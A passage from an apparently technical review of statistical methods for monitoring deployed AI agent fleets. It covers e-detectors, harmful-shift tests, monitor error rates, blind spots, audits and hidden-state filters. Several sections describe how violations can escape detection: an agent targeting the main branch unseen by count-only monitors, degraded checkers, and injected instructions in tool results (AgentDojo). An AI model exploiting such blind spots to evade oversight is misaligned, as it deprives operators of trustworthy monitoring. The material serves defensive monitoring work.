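| 19.2 | 2,900 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20.8 | 370 | 150 |
| 21.6 | 150 | 50 |

About one time in six, the true rate will be more than one standard error above the estimate. This affects the detector designed for a small rise most, because a baseline that is 4% too low looks like a permanent 4% rise. Ward and colleagues also warn that small but consistent errors in the background estimate show up as anomalies over long periods. As a partial remedy, they suggest setting a minimum size of rise, below which the detector ignores the evidence.

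Quadrupling the history from 30 days to 120 only halves the standard error of the estimated normal alert rate. An estimate off by one standard error would then put the first detector's mean time to false alarm at about 600 or 1,700 days, depending on the direction of the error, instead of 370 or 2,900. But a fleet that changes its model every month or two may never have 120 comparable days.

A self-starting chart avoids a separate estimation period by comparing each day with all the days before it. It relies on a property of Poisson counts. If the rate has stayed the same for $t$ days, and the total over those days is $N$, then the latest day's count follows a binomial distribution:

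$$X_t \mid N \sim \text{Binomial}\left(N, \frac{1}{t}\right)$$

Given the total number of alerts, the chart can calculate exactly how surprising a day's count is without knowing the baseline rate. Suppose there were 600 alerts in the first 30 days and 30 on day 31. If the rate hasn't changed, day 31's expected share of the 630 alerts is 20.3, and the actual count is 2.2 standard deviations higher. With only two earlier days and 40 alerts between them, a count of 30 would be 1.7 standard deviations above its expected value.

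A self-starting chart has its best chance of detecting a shift soon after it happens, because data from after the shift enter the average that new data are compared with. If the rate rises from 20 to 30 after 30 days, then 30 days later the average of all past days is 25, and the 50% rise looks like a 20% rise.

### A score that cannot grow on average

Some newer methods guarantee a limit on false alarms across a range of possible baseline alert rates. They work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. A bettor starts with one dollar and stakes part of it on each new observation, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if no shift has occurred. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a shift.

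Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the score after $t$ observations as

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \beta_i (z_i - \varepsilon)\right)$$

For a fleet, $z_i$ would be 1 if task $i$ produces an alert and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ would be the highest acceptable probability of an alert. The bet $\beta_i$ may depend on earlier tasks but not on task $i$, and it must be small enough to keep the score from going negative. If the probability of an alert, given everything so far, is at most $\varepsilon$, each factor averages at most 1.

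With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001 and $\beta$ = 0.5, an alert multiplies the score by 1.5 and a task without one multiplies it by 0.99995. The logarithms of these factors are the weights of the Bernoulli CUSUM, so the bet is a likelihood ratio for a 50% rise in the alert rate. Over a day of 200,000 tasks with $X$ alerts, the score changes by a factor of about $1.5^X e^{-10}$. This factor averages 1 if the fleet's rate is 20 alerts a day and 0.61 if the rate is 19.

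Ville's inequality turns the score into a test. If a score starts at 1, never goes negative and can't grow on average, its chance of ever reaching $c$ is at most $1/c$. If the chance were higher, someone who started with one dollar and stopped betting at $c$ would end up with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible when every bet is fair or worse. An operator who acts when the score reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever acting without cause, however long the fleet runs and however often anyone checks the score.

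Statisticians call a score with this property an e-process, defined as a non-negative sequence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops watching, under every distribution that counts as "no shift". Likelihood ratios are examples, but e-processes also exist for problems where nobody can write down a likelihood.

The same idea gives a confidence sequence, which is a range for an unknown quantity that stays valid however often it is updated. To build a 99% sequence for the alert rate, one runs a separate score against every candidate rate and keeps the rates whose scores have never reached 100. The resulting range has a 99% chance of never missing the true rate. It is wider than an ordinary 99% interval, which would eventually miss the true rate if recalculated every day.

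### From a test to a detector

A single score started on day 1 detects later shifts poorly because it keeps falling while nothing is wrong, like a CUSUM without resets. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process every day. The combined statistic, which they call an e-detector, is a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts detector if the scores are added up, or of CUSUM if only the largest is kept.

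The guarantee has a short proof. Starting a new score each day is like putting in one more dollar a day. Without a shift, the total is on average no more than the money put in, so the average total at a false alarm is at most the average number of days until then. If the detector raises an alarm only when the total reaches 1,000, the mean time to false alarm is at least 1,000 days. The proof needs no simulation and doesn't require false alarms to be very rare.

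Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum when the operator doesn't have enough history to justify a lower threshold, because the sum always reaches a given threshold first or at the same time. They also bound the delay. If daily log-evidence after the shift has mean $D$ and variance $V$, the worst average delay is at most

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D} + \frac{V}{D^2} + 1$$

For the 50% rise and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 5.2 days, compared with 3.2 days from the delay law. The bound is valid at this value of $\gamma$, whereas the law holds only as $\gamma$ becomes large.

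An e-detector can also allow for an uncertain baseline. The operator might bet against "at most 21.6 alerts a day", two standard errors above the estimate of 20. The guarantee then holds for every true rate up to 21.6. To first order, the delay grows from 3.2 days to 4.7 for a rise from 20 to 30. For a rise to 24, it grows from 18 days to 54, because much of that rise now falls within the range treated as normal.

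Anytime-valid methods still depend on assumptions. If a shared daily factor with a standard deviation of 10%, as in the earlier calculation, makes the fleet's counts more variable, the multiplier $1.5^X e^{-10}$ averages 1.7 at the baseline rather than 1. The score then grows on average without any shift, and the false-alarm guarantee fails.

The operator can instead use a bet that works however much the counts vary between days, multiplying the score by $1 + 0.049(X - 20)$. This factor is positive for every possible count and averages 1 whenever the expected count is 20. But a day with 30 alerts multiplies the score by only 1.5, compared with 8.7 for the Poisson likelihood ratio. To first order, the delay in detecting a 50% rise grows from 3.2 days to about 18. Runs of bad days still cause trouble, because after one bad day the expected count for the next is above 20.

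Shin and colleagues use a bet of this kind, which needs few assumptions, to look for an improvement in the average points difference of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, from at most −1 to more than 1. They assume only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. A model of the scores would have been hard to defend, because both their average and their spread changed from season to season. The detector guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it finds the improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

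### Ever raising a false alarm

A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter than a limit on the mean time to one. A detector with $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days will almost certainly raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas one that satisfies Ville's bound at 1% has at least a 99% chance of never raising one.

Shin and colleagues show how to get the stricter guarantee from an e-detector. Instead of each starting at 1, the daily scores start at weights that add up to at most 1, so later scores must start very small. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. If the score that starts on day $j$ gets a weight of $1/(j(j+1))$ and the false-alarm limit is 1%, a 50% rise takes about 4.3 days to detect if it happens on day 10, and about 8.5 days if it happens on day 1,000.

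The stricter bound suits an operator whose alarm triggers something hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a product. If a fleet runs for years and its alarms only start an investigation, an occasional false alarm is usually worth accepting to keep the detection delay from growing.

### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

Several papers use these tools to test whether a change in the data has made a deployed machine-learning model wrong more often. The models are mostly classifiers and other predictors rather than agents, but the problem is similar.

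Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, present a method that aims to warn only of harmful shifts, because retraining a model that already handles new kinds of input well would waste effort. The method assumes that someone soon supplies the correct answer, or label, for each prediction. Before deployment, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate. After deployment, it uses a confidence sequence to calculate a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' error probabilities, whatever kind of shift occurs.

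An average since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. If the example fleet ran for a year at 20 alerts a day and then a month at 30, its overall average would be 20.8. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average over all steps so far. A method that considers later starting points is better suited to a fleet with a long quiet history. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats harmful shifts as this kind of change-point problem and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the error rises more.

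Labels are often missing. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by training a second model to estimate how wrong the first one is on each input. The estimates are poor, but the method still works if they rank most of the bad predictions above the good ones. It uses labelled data from before deployment to choose a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones, then tracks the share of new inputs whose estimated error is above the cutoff. An operator's monitor is similar to the second model, and its alerts are similar to the inputs above the cutoff.

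The researchers compared this method with a simpler one that puts the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. On thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the cutoff method detected 83% of harmful shifts and 11% of its alarms were false, compared with 67% and 41% for the simpler method. These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods perform, because the study counted a shift as harmful only if the same test would have caught it using the true errors.

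Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models to predict income from US census data in one state in 2014 and tested them on data from other states and later years, with the shift starting at observation 3,300. The cutoff method detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler method detected 1%. The cutoff method detected them at observation 3,727 on average, and 2% of its alarms were false.

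The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the share of inputs that are above the cutoff but have small errors does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held only about half the time. When it failed, the increase was often less than 0.01, which they consider very small. That may be true for models with frequent errors, but in the example fleet, where one task in 10,000 produces an alert, an extra 0.01 would multiply the alert rate by about 100.

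*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for when the normal alert rate is unknown. It builds on conformal test martingales, which rank each new observation by how strange it is compared with earlier ones. If the distribution of the data has not changed, every rank is equally likely, whatever that distribution is. A betting score grows when strange observations come too often, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm.

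Standard versions of this method raise alarms for harmless changes too. *WATCH* reweights earlier observations to allow for mild changes in the inputs. In the paper's example of a model that predicts sepsis, a somewhat younger group of patients should not trigger an alarm, because the training data included many young patients and their risk is easy to predict. A much older group, or a new microbe that is especially severe in children, should trigger one. *WATCH* also tracks a second score based only on the inputs. If the main score raises an alarm and the second doesn't, the likely cause is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes rather than in the inputs themselves.

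An operator could rank daily alert totals in the same way without knowing the baseline rate, but detection would be slower. In *WATCH*'s betting rule, one observation can multiply the score by at most 1.5, so reaching a threshold of 100 takes at least 12 days with one observation per day. The plain ranking also assumes that the order of the days doesn't matter, which is false if Mondays are always busy or bad days come in runs.

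Timans and colleagues assume nothing about the type of shift. They take a model with an adjustable setting, such as its cutoff for flagging outliers, and run one betting score for each possible value. When a value's score reaches the threshold, they remove that value from the list of safe ones. If the list becomes empty, the model itself needs an update. Each value's false-alarm guarantee holds over time, but there is no joint guarantee over all values, so an operator who ran one score per customer group would still need the stricter thresholds required for running many detectors at once. Their method also needs labels. With alerts in place of labels, it can show that the alert rate has risen above a chosen level, but it can't distinguish more frequent agent failures from a change in the monitor.

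### A baseline that moves

An operator who knows each day's task count can adjust these detectors for busy days, as with CUSUM. In the GLR, $b$ becomes the sum of the daily expected counts since the starting day. In a self-starting chart, the day's share of all tasks so far replaces $1/t$.

Weekly patterns are harder to handle if the kind of work changes as well as the amount, for example if agents do riskier tasks at weekends. The operator then needs a separate rate for weekends or for each day of the week, but 30 days contain only four or five Saturdays. A rate of 20 alerts a day estimated from four days has a standard error of 2.2 alerts, nearly three times the error from the full month. Grouping days with similar work gives each estimate more data.

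A moving average of recent counts adjusts to a changing baseline automatically, but it lags. If the workload grows by 1% a day, the average of the last 30 days is about 15% below the current level, which the detector treats as a permanent rise in the alert rate. Ward and colleagues show the same problem in simulated data with a background that rises and falls like a wave. When they used an average of past counts as the baseline, evidence for a burst peaked each time the background rose, although there was no burst. An average centred on the current moment removed the bias, but it delays detection because it needs future data.

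Deciding whether to reset the baseline is harder when a new model version is released. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the operational question for a deployed system is whether it has entered a new regime, and that guarantees set up under the old regime may then need to be suspended and rebuilt. The paper offers no data, but the argument fits a fleet well. A release is a legitimate reason to estimate a new baseline, but it is also a likely cause of a harmful shift. If the operator resets the baseline after every release and a new version fails 50% more often, that higher failure rate becomes the baseline.

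Running both versions side by side avoids this. Suppose half of the example fleet's tasks go to a new version with a 50% higher failure rate, so the old version produces 10 alerts a day and the new one 15. If the operator looks only at the new version's share of alerts, which rises from 50% to 60%, the information per day is about 0.50, and detection takes about 14 days at $\gamma = 1{,}000$. With a tenth of the tasks on the new version, it takes about 36 days. Both are much slower than the 3.2 days for a known baseline and a fleet-wide shift, but the comparison needs no estimate of the baseline, and a busy week or a broken tool that affects both versions equally doesn't distort it.

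Some fleets change gradually between releases, for instance because agents store what they learn. An adaptive control chart allows for this by continually re-estimating its limits from recent behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and adaptive limits in simulated groups of agents that learn from one another. The fixed limits repeatedly flagged ordinary learning, which the adaptive limits mostly avoided. But adaptive limits can also adjust to a slow harmful change and fail to detect it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

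An operator can run an adaptive detector for sudden shifts alongside a second detector whose baseline only people can change. The second can catch gradual shifts that the first may absorb into its baseline. It will also raise alarms about harmless drift, but after each alarm someone has to explain the change before adding it to the baseline.

### Clock time and task time

Agents act at irregular intervals. One may call a tool every second or two, while another may wait minutes for a person's approval. A monitor whose memory is set in seconds can therefore behave very differently on two agents that make the same mistakes.

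In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) studied monitors that track the level of trouble during a single agent's run. Each error raises the level, which decays over time. The main monitor used a half-life of 150 seconds and flagged the agent whenever the level was at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs of 25 to 59 actions each through this monitor, changing only the time between actions.

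| Seconds between actions | Runs in which the level reached 0.7 | Median flags per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

When the agents took one action per second, the level stayed at or above 0.7 after first reaching it, so the monitor flagged every later action. The monitor flagged almost nothing when the agents behaved identically but took one action per minute.

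A simpler monitor shows why. Modgil tested one that adds 0.15 for each error and has the same half-life. If half of the actions are errors, the level settles where the average gain per action equals the decay between actions. For actions $\Delta$ seconds apart, that is at about

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.15}{1 - 2^{-\Delta/150}}$$

This is above 0.7 only if actions are less than about 25 seconds apart. At longer intervals, the level drains faster than errors can fill it. On the recorded runs, this monitor also went from flagging constantly to never flagging as the interval grew. A CUSUM that updated once per action gave the same 26 flags at every interval, because its formula does not include time.

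Modgil timed five debugging runs with a small, fast model to measure how quickly agents act. The median gap between actions was 1.5 seconds, well within the range where the monitor flags constantly. A later correction limits this finding to the model, software and session lengths he measured. In a companion paper, a production system with larger models acted more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the monitor had too little evidence rather than too much.

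The choice between clock time and task time also matters for a detector that uses fleet totals. A CUSUM that updates after each task accounts for a changing workload, but its false alarms come more often when the fleet does more tasks per day. If it averages 200 million tasks before a false alarm, that is 1,000 days at 200,000 tasks a day but 667 days at 300,000. An operator whose fleet is growing therefore has to keep raising the threshold to hold the yearly number of false alarms constant.

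## What can alerts not reveal about the true failure rate?

The example has so far assumed a perfect monitor, but real monitors miss some failures and flag some clean tasks. Let $n$ be the number of tasks a day, $p$ the failure rate, $s$ the monitor's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and $f$ its false-alert rate (the share of failure-free tasks it flags). The average number of alerts a day is then

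$$\lambda = n\left[\,ps + (1-p)f\,\right]$$

Even if the operator knows the workload, they can learn only the value in the brackets from years of totals. That value depends on three unknowns, and a change in one can affect the totals exactly as a change in another would, so the totals do not identify $p$.

Suppose the monitor raises no false alerts and catches 90% of failures, so 20 failures a day produce 18 alerts. A new model version then raises the failure rate by half, and the monitor catches only 60% of the new version's failures. There are now 30 failures a day but still 18 alerts, and missed failures have risen from 2 a day to 12. Under the Poisson model, the daily alert counts have the same distribution as before, so no detector can find the shift from them, however long it runs.

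An alarm can also occur when the agents haven't changed. If failures stay at 20 a day and the monitor's sensitivity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, alerts rise from 12 to 18 a day. The same increase would occur if the monitor started flagging 3 in every 100,000 clean tasks.

The operator can detect a shift without knowing $s$ and $f$, because past totals give the baseline alert rate directly. But both have to stay constant, and there is good reason to doubt that they will. Anand and Singh (*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, 2026) point out that a system that checks agents' work can rely on the same broken tool it is supposed to detect. The broken tool then causes more failures and also lowers the system's sensitivity to them.

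Changing the monitor also changes the number of alerts. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks the inputs and outputs of customer-facing agents. On the paper's own benchmark, the system had a false-approval rate of 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for a generic guardrail based on a language model. If these are the shares of bad interactions that got through, switching from the generic guardrail to Uber's would raise the number of correct alerts by 27% with no change in the agents. The Uber system also uses production traffic to keep refining its lists of allowed and blocked requests, so its error rates probably change over time by design.

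An operator who can bound the alerts' error rates can also bound the failure rate. If there are no false alerts and sensitivity is between 0.6 and 0.9, 18 alerts a day imply 20 to 30 failures a day. That range is too wide to be useful here because it runs from the example's baseline to its raised rate.

### How monitor errors slow detection

Missed failures delay detection only modestly if the monitor's sensitivity $s$ is constant. The information per day is proportional to $s$, so a monitor that catches 60% of failures detects the 50% rise in 5.3 days, compared with 3.2 days for one that catches them all.

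False alerts can be far more harmful because clean tasks outnumber failures by about 10,000 to one. In the table, the monitor catches every failure and the shift always adds 10 alerts a day. The delays are calculated from the delay law using a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 days.

| False-alert rate | Alerts per day before and after | Correct alerts before the shift | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
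| None | 20 and 30 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22 and 32 | 91% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 and 50 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 220 and 230 | 9% | 31 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,020 and 2,030 | 1% | 280 |

For a false-alert rate of 1 in 1,000, the closer approximation for small shifts gives a delay of about 20 days rather than 31, which is still more than six times the delay without false alerts. Once false alerts far outnumber true ones, doubling them roughly doubles the delay given by the law.

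The 31-day delay also holds only if false alerts are independent. If their rate fluctuates by 10% from day to day across the whole fleet, the variance of the daily total rises from 220 to about 620, and the delay grows to about 86 days. A lasting change is worse because it can look like a change in failures. If the false-alert rate drifts from 1 in 1,000 to 1.05 in 1,000, the total rises by 10 alerts a day, the same as when failures rise by half.

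A false-alert rate of 1 in 1,000 is low by current research standards. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On two benchmarks, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean cases, the best-informed monitors caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were designed to detect. A monitor that flagged 5% of clean tasks would produce 10,000 false alerts a day in the example fleet. Even if it caught every failure, the delay under the law would be almost four years.

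The false-alert rate in the formula is per task, but monitors often check a task many times. Gao calculates that if each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alert, the task has a 40% chance of at least one. An operator who uses a test report's per-check rate in the formula could therefore underestimate the false-alert rate by a factor of eight.

### Silence and blind spots

If a fleet that normally has 20 alerts a day has none, a broken monitor is a much more likely explanation than agents that have stopped failing. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the probability of a day without alerts at the baseline rate is about two in a billion.

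A lack of alerts about one kind of failure is harder to interpret. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that agents have started leaking customer data in one task per 100,000, or two leaks a day. The operator also thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor can recognise leaks, in which case it catches half of them. After ten days without an alert about a leak, the operator can practically rule out leaks that the monitor would recognise, because they would have produced ten alerts on average. But the chance that leaks are happening has only fallen from 50% to 33%. More days without alerts won't lower it further, because a monitor that can't recognise leaks produces no alerts about them whether or not they are happening.

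Alert totals can't reveal a kind of failure that the monitor flags no more often than clean tasks, however large the fleet is. For instance, a monitor may detect that an agent requested a client's credit history but not whether the client consented, so a request made without consent looks the same as a permitted one.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general result of this kind. They describe an agent's risk by a few numbers. For a coding agent, these might be its rate of destructive operations, how far it strays from its task, and the extent of its privileges. A violation moves these numbers in some direction $\mu$. Each monitor measures only some of the numbers, either from what the agent attempts before any safeguard acts or from the resulting levels.

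The push in the agent's attempts shows up at the next reading if the monitors can detect it directly. Otherwise it may still leak into a level that one of them measures, but this takes longer. In one of the paper's simulations, the signal of a directly visible violation grew in proportion to time, while the signal of a leaking one at first grew with the square of the elapsed time. A safeguard that holds the levels near normal can also hide the leak, which is a reason to monitor attempts as well as outcomes.

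Some violations never leak into anything that the monitors read. Their directions form the set

$$\mathcal{N} = \ker H^a \cap \bigcap_{j \ge 0} \ker\left(H^x A^j\right)$$

Here $H^a$ describes what the monitors measure about attempts, $H^x$ describes what they measure about levels, and $A$ describes how the levels return to normal and affect one another. The kernel, $\ker$, of a matrix contains the vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Adding monitors of the same types, taking readings more often or reducing noise does not help detect a violation in $\mathcal{N}$. In a simulation of such a violation, the estimated probability that something was wrong stayed at its starting value.

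The paper's example is a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but never check their targets. If the agent directs the same number of operations at the main branch instead of a scratch branch, the counts stay the same, so only a monitor that checks targets can detect the change.

The proof assumes a linear model in which a violation changes the average of the readings but not their variability. If a violation made the readings more erratic, an operator could detect it from their variance. Many real blind spots are probably only partial. In the paper's model, the information that monitored attempts provide about a push grows with the square of the push's visible part. If only a tenth of a push is visible, detecting it takes about 100 times as long as detecting a fully visible one.

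### Correcting for known errors

An operator who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve the first equation for the failure rate. With $a$ for the alert rate per task,

$$p = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a monitor catches every failure, flags one clean task in 1,000, and raises 220 alerts in 200,000 tasks, the correction gives the right answer of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks.

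The correction is very sensitive to errors in $f$ when failures are rare. If the operator believes the false-alert rate is 1.05 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the formula gives half the true failure rate. To estimate $f$ with a standard error of 5% of its value, the operator would need about 400,000 tasks known to be clean, or two days of the fleet's work. Errors in $s$ matter less. With few false alerts, overestimating the sensitivity by 10% makes the failure rate about 9% too low.

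Both error rates have to come from test cases with known outcomes. A large fall in sensitivity shows up with fairly few planted failures. Out of 50, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 45 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, while one with a sensitivity of 0.6 flags 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

The test cases must resemble the failures that now occur. Replaying old transcripts to the monitor will reveal a change in the monitor, but not a change in what the agents' failures look like. In the hidden shift described above, the monitor might still catch 90% of the old version's failures but only 60% of the new version's. The operator would need failures from the new version to detect this, and failures that a tester can provoke may be easier to spot than those that happen naturally.

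Gao shows that a monitor's error rates can change substantially from one set of cases to another. Part of the study used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of agents' tools. Two monitors had thresholds meant to limit false alerts to 10%, but on new cases they flagged 18.7% and 20.0%. Another monitor scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alerts, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. That sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. Each case combined ten attempts at one task, so the figures don't describe a single run.

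Gao also gives the number of independent clean cases needed to set a threshold at all. To be $1-\delta$ confident that the false-alert rate is at most $\alpha$, the tester needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 clean cases. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000. These minimums are enough only if the alert threshold is above the score of every clean case, and a threshold that high may cause the monitor to miss most failures.

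### Comparing two monitors

Capture–recapture can estimate the number of failures without test cases. Ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For agents, two monitors play the part of the two catches. If monitor A flags $n_A$ failures, monitor B flags $n_B$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

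$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}$$

In 30 days at the baseline rate, the example fleet has about 600 failures. Suppose A catches 360 of them and B catches 300, including 180 that A also catches. The failures B catches can be used as a sample to test A. Since A caught 180 of those 300, its sensitivity is about 60%, so the estimated total is 360 divided by 0.6, or 600 failures. The standard error of this estimate is about 20.

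The method assumes that the monitors are independent, meaning that A is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not B catches it. Two monitors that use similar models or read the same logs will probably tend to catch the same failures. Suppose that half of the 600 failures are easy to catch, and that A catches 90% of these and B 80%. Of the hard half, A catches 30% and B 20%. A still flags 360 failures and B 300, but they now have 234 in common, so the estimate falls to 462. The estimate also leaves out any failures that neither monitor can detect.

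False alerts have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. If each monitor also independently flags one clean task in 1,000, each produces 6,000 false alerts a month, but both monitors flag only about six of the same clean tasks. The formula would then give more than 215,000 failures. To avoid this, someone has to review about 12,500 alerts a month and remove the false ones before applying the formula.

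Hui and Walter proposed a way to avoid that review in 1980, in work on medical tests. Applied to agents, their method uses two monitors, A and B, on two groups of agents with different failure rates. In each group, the operator counts the tasks that both monitors flag, those that only A flags and those that only B flags. These six counts are enough to solve for six unknowns: two failure rates, two sensitivities and two false-alert rates. The method assumes that the monitors' errors are independent and that each monitor has the same error rates in both groups. The second assumption would be hard to defend if the operator compared refund agents with coding agents.

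### Random audits

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of tasks, whether or not a monitor flagged them. Every failure then has the same chance of being selected, including the kinds that no monitor can detect.

Checking only a sample of tasks makes detection slower. If auditors check 5% of the example fleet's tasks and make no mistakes, they find one failure per day before the shift and 1.5 per day after it. They have 5% of the information of a perfect monitor, so the delay is 20 times as long, or about 64 days by the law. If they check 0.2% of tasks, the delay is more than four years. The closer approximation gives about 35 days at 5% and 260 days at 0.2%, although one false alarm per 1,000 days is again a lax limit when auditors find failures so rarely.

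Auditing 5% means checking 10,000 tasks a day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 100 people. Auditing 0.2% would take about four.

Audits can also put an upper limit on the failure rate without waiting for a shift. By the same formula that Gao uses for thresholds, it takes about 30,000 audits with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 400 audits a day, this takes 75 days. A fleet whose rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would average three failures in 30,000 tasks and would have none only 5% of the time. A fleet with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have none about 74% of the time.

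The operator can save a lot of work by treating flagged and unflagged tasks separately. With a false-alert rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewing every alert takes 220 to 230 reviews a day. If reviewers recognise every false alert, the daily count reaching the detector again rises from 20 to 30, and the detection delay drops from 31 days back to 3.2. Reviewing alerts this way removes the false-alert rate $f$ from the problem, but the operator can still estimate only the product $ps$.

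Audits of unflagged tasks can find the failures that the monitor misses. In the hidden shift, where failures rise by half and sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6, missed failures rise from 2 to 12 a day. Auditors who check 5% of unflagged tasks would find an average of 0.1 failures a day before the shift and 0.6 after it, and by the law they would detect the change in about 12 days. Audits spread over all tasks would take 64 days, because they would also count failures that the monitor catches, which makes the relative increase smaller.

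The operator can also audit suspicious-looking tasks more often and weight each result by the inverse of that task's chance of selection. But every task must have some chance of being audited. Failures that no monitor can recognise look like ordinary tasks, so auditors will sample them only at the lowest rate.

Auditors also have a sensitivity and a false-alert rate. If they wrongly report one clean task in 1,000 as a failure, then at 5% coverage they report 11 failures a day before the shift and 11.5 after it, and the delay in detecting the shift grows to about 620 days. An auditor who reads the same log as the monitor may also miss the same failures, a problem that asking the client about consent avoids.

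### Inferring a hidden state

Some researchers treat the condition of the system as a hidden state and estimate it from whatever signals are available. Anand and Singh use a hidden Markov filter, which assumes that a tool is either healthy or degraded and switches between the two at random. If $d_{t-1}$ is yesterday's probability that the tool is degraded, $\alpha$ the chance that a healthy tool degrades and $\beta$ the chance that a degraded one recovers, the filter first calculates

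$$\tilde{d}_t = (1-\beta)\,d_{t-1} + \alpha\,(1 - d_{t-1})$$

Bayes' rule then updates the probability that the tool is degraded, using today's signal, such as a mismatch between two results. This is Shiryaev's two-step calculation with the possibility of recovery added. It also requires the probability $u$ of a signal from a degraded tool and the probability $v$ of a signal from a healthy one.

Anand and Singh set $v$ at 2% and simulated how many steps the filter took to reach a 90% probability that a tool had degraded. The average was 5.1 steps when $u$ was 30% and 1.03 when $u$ was 99%. When $u$ and $v$ were equal, choosing checks according to the filter's estimate did not help, because the signal carried no information. The data were synthetic, and the filter was given the true values of $u$ and $v$. A real operator would have to estimate them, which again requires tools whose condition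 is known.

A wrong value can reverse the conclusion. With $u$ at 30% and $v$ at 2%, a signal multiplies the odds of degradation by 15, and a step without one multiplies them by 0.71. Suppose a degraded tool actually gives a signal in only 10% of steps. It then gives signals five times as often as a healthy tool, but the average evidence per step is slightly negative. If we ignore the small allowance for new faults, the filter will tend to conclude that the degraded tool is healthy. This happens whenever the true probability of a signal from a degraded tool is below about 11%.

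Treating the monitor's sensitivity as another hidden quantity does not solve the problem either. Suppose an operator assigns a 10% chance to a raised failure rate and a 10% chance to reduced sensitivity, treats the two as independent, and then sees an average of 18 alerts a day for a long time.

| Failure rate | Sensitivity | Expected alerts per day | Probability at the start | Probability after a long run |
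|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 18 | 81% | 98.8% |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 27 | 9% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 12 | 9% | 0% |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 18 | 1% | 1.2% |

The data rule out the two combinations that predict 27 or 12 alerts. They can't distinguish the other two, whose odds remain at the operator's initial 81 to 1. If the hidden shift has happened, the operator has become more confident in the wrong answer, since their estimated probability of a raised failure rate has dropped from 10% to 1.2%.

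Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a much larger model of this type. It monitors a deployed AI system's inputs and actions and estimates how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model. It starts with a prior for each source of risk, which someone sets before deployment, for instance from the origin of a dataset or the robustness of a model, and it updates these estimates after every interaction.

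In the paper's worked example, an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines is asked about combining two drugs and answers with unusual confidence and no source. CENTRY had assigned such an answer a 4% probability, so it counts as surprising. CENTRY then estimates the probability of raised risk at 98% for the data, 1% for the hardware and 4% for the model. Banerjee and Raju chose the distributions behind these three figures to illustrate the method, so the example shows how CENTRY would act on such a conclusion but provides no evidence that it could reach one from real interactions.

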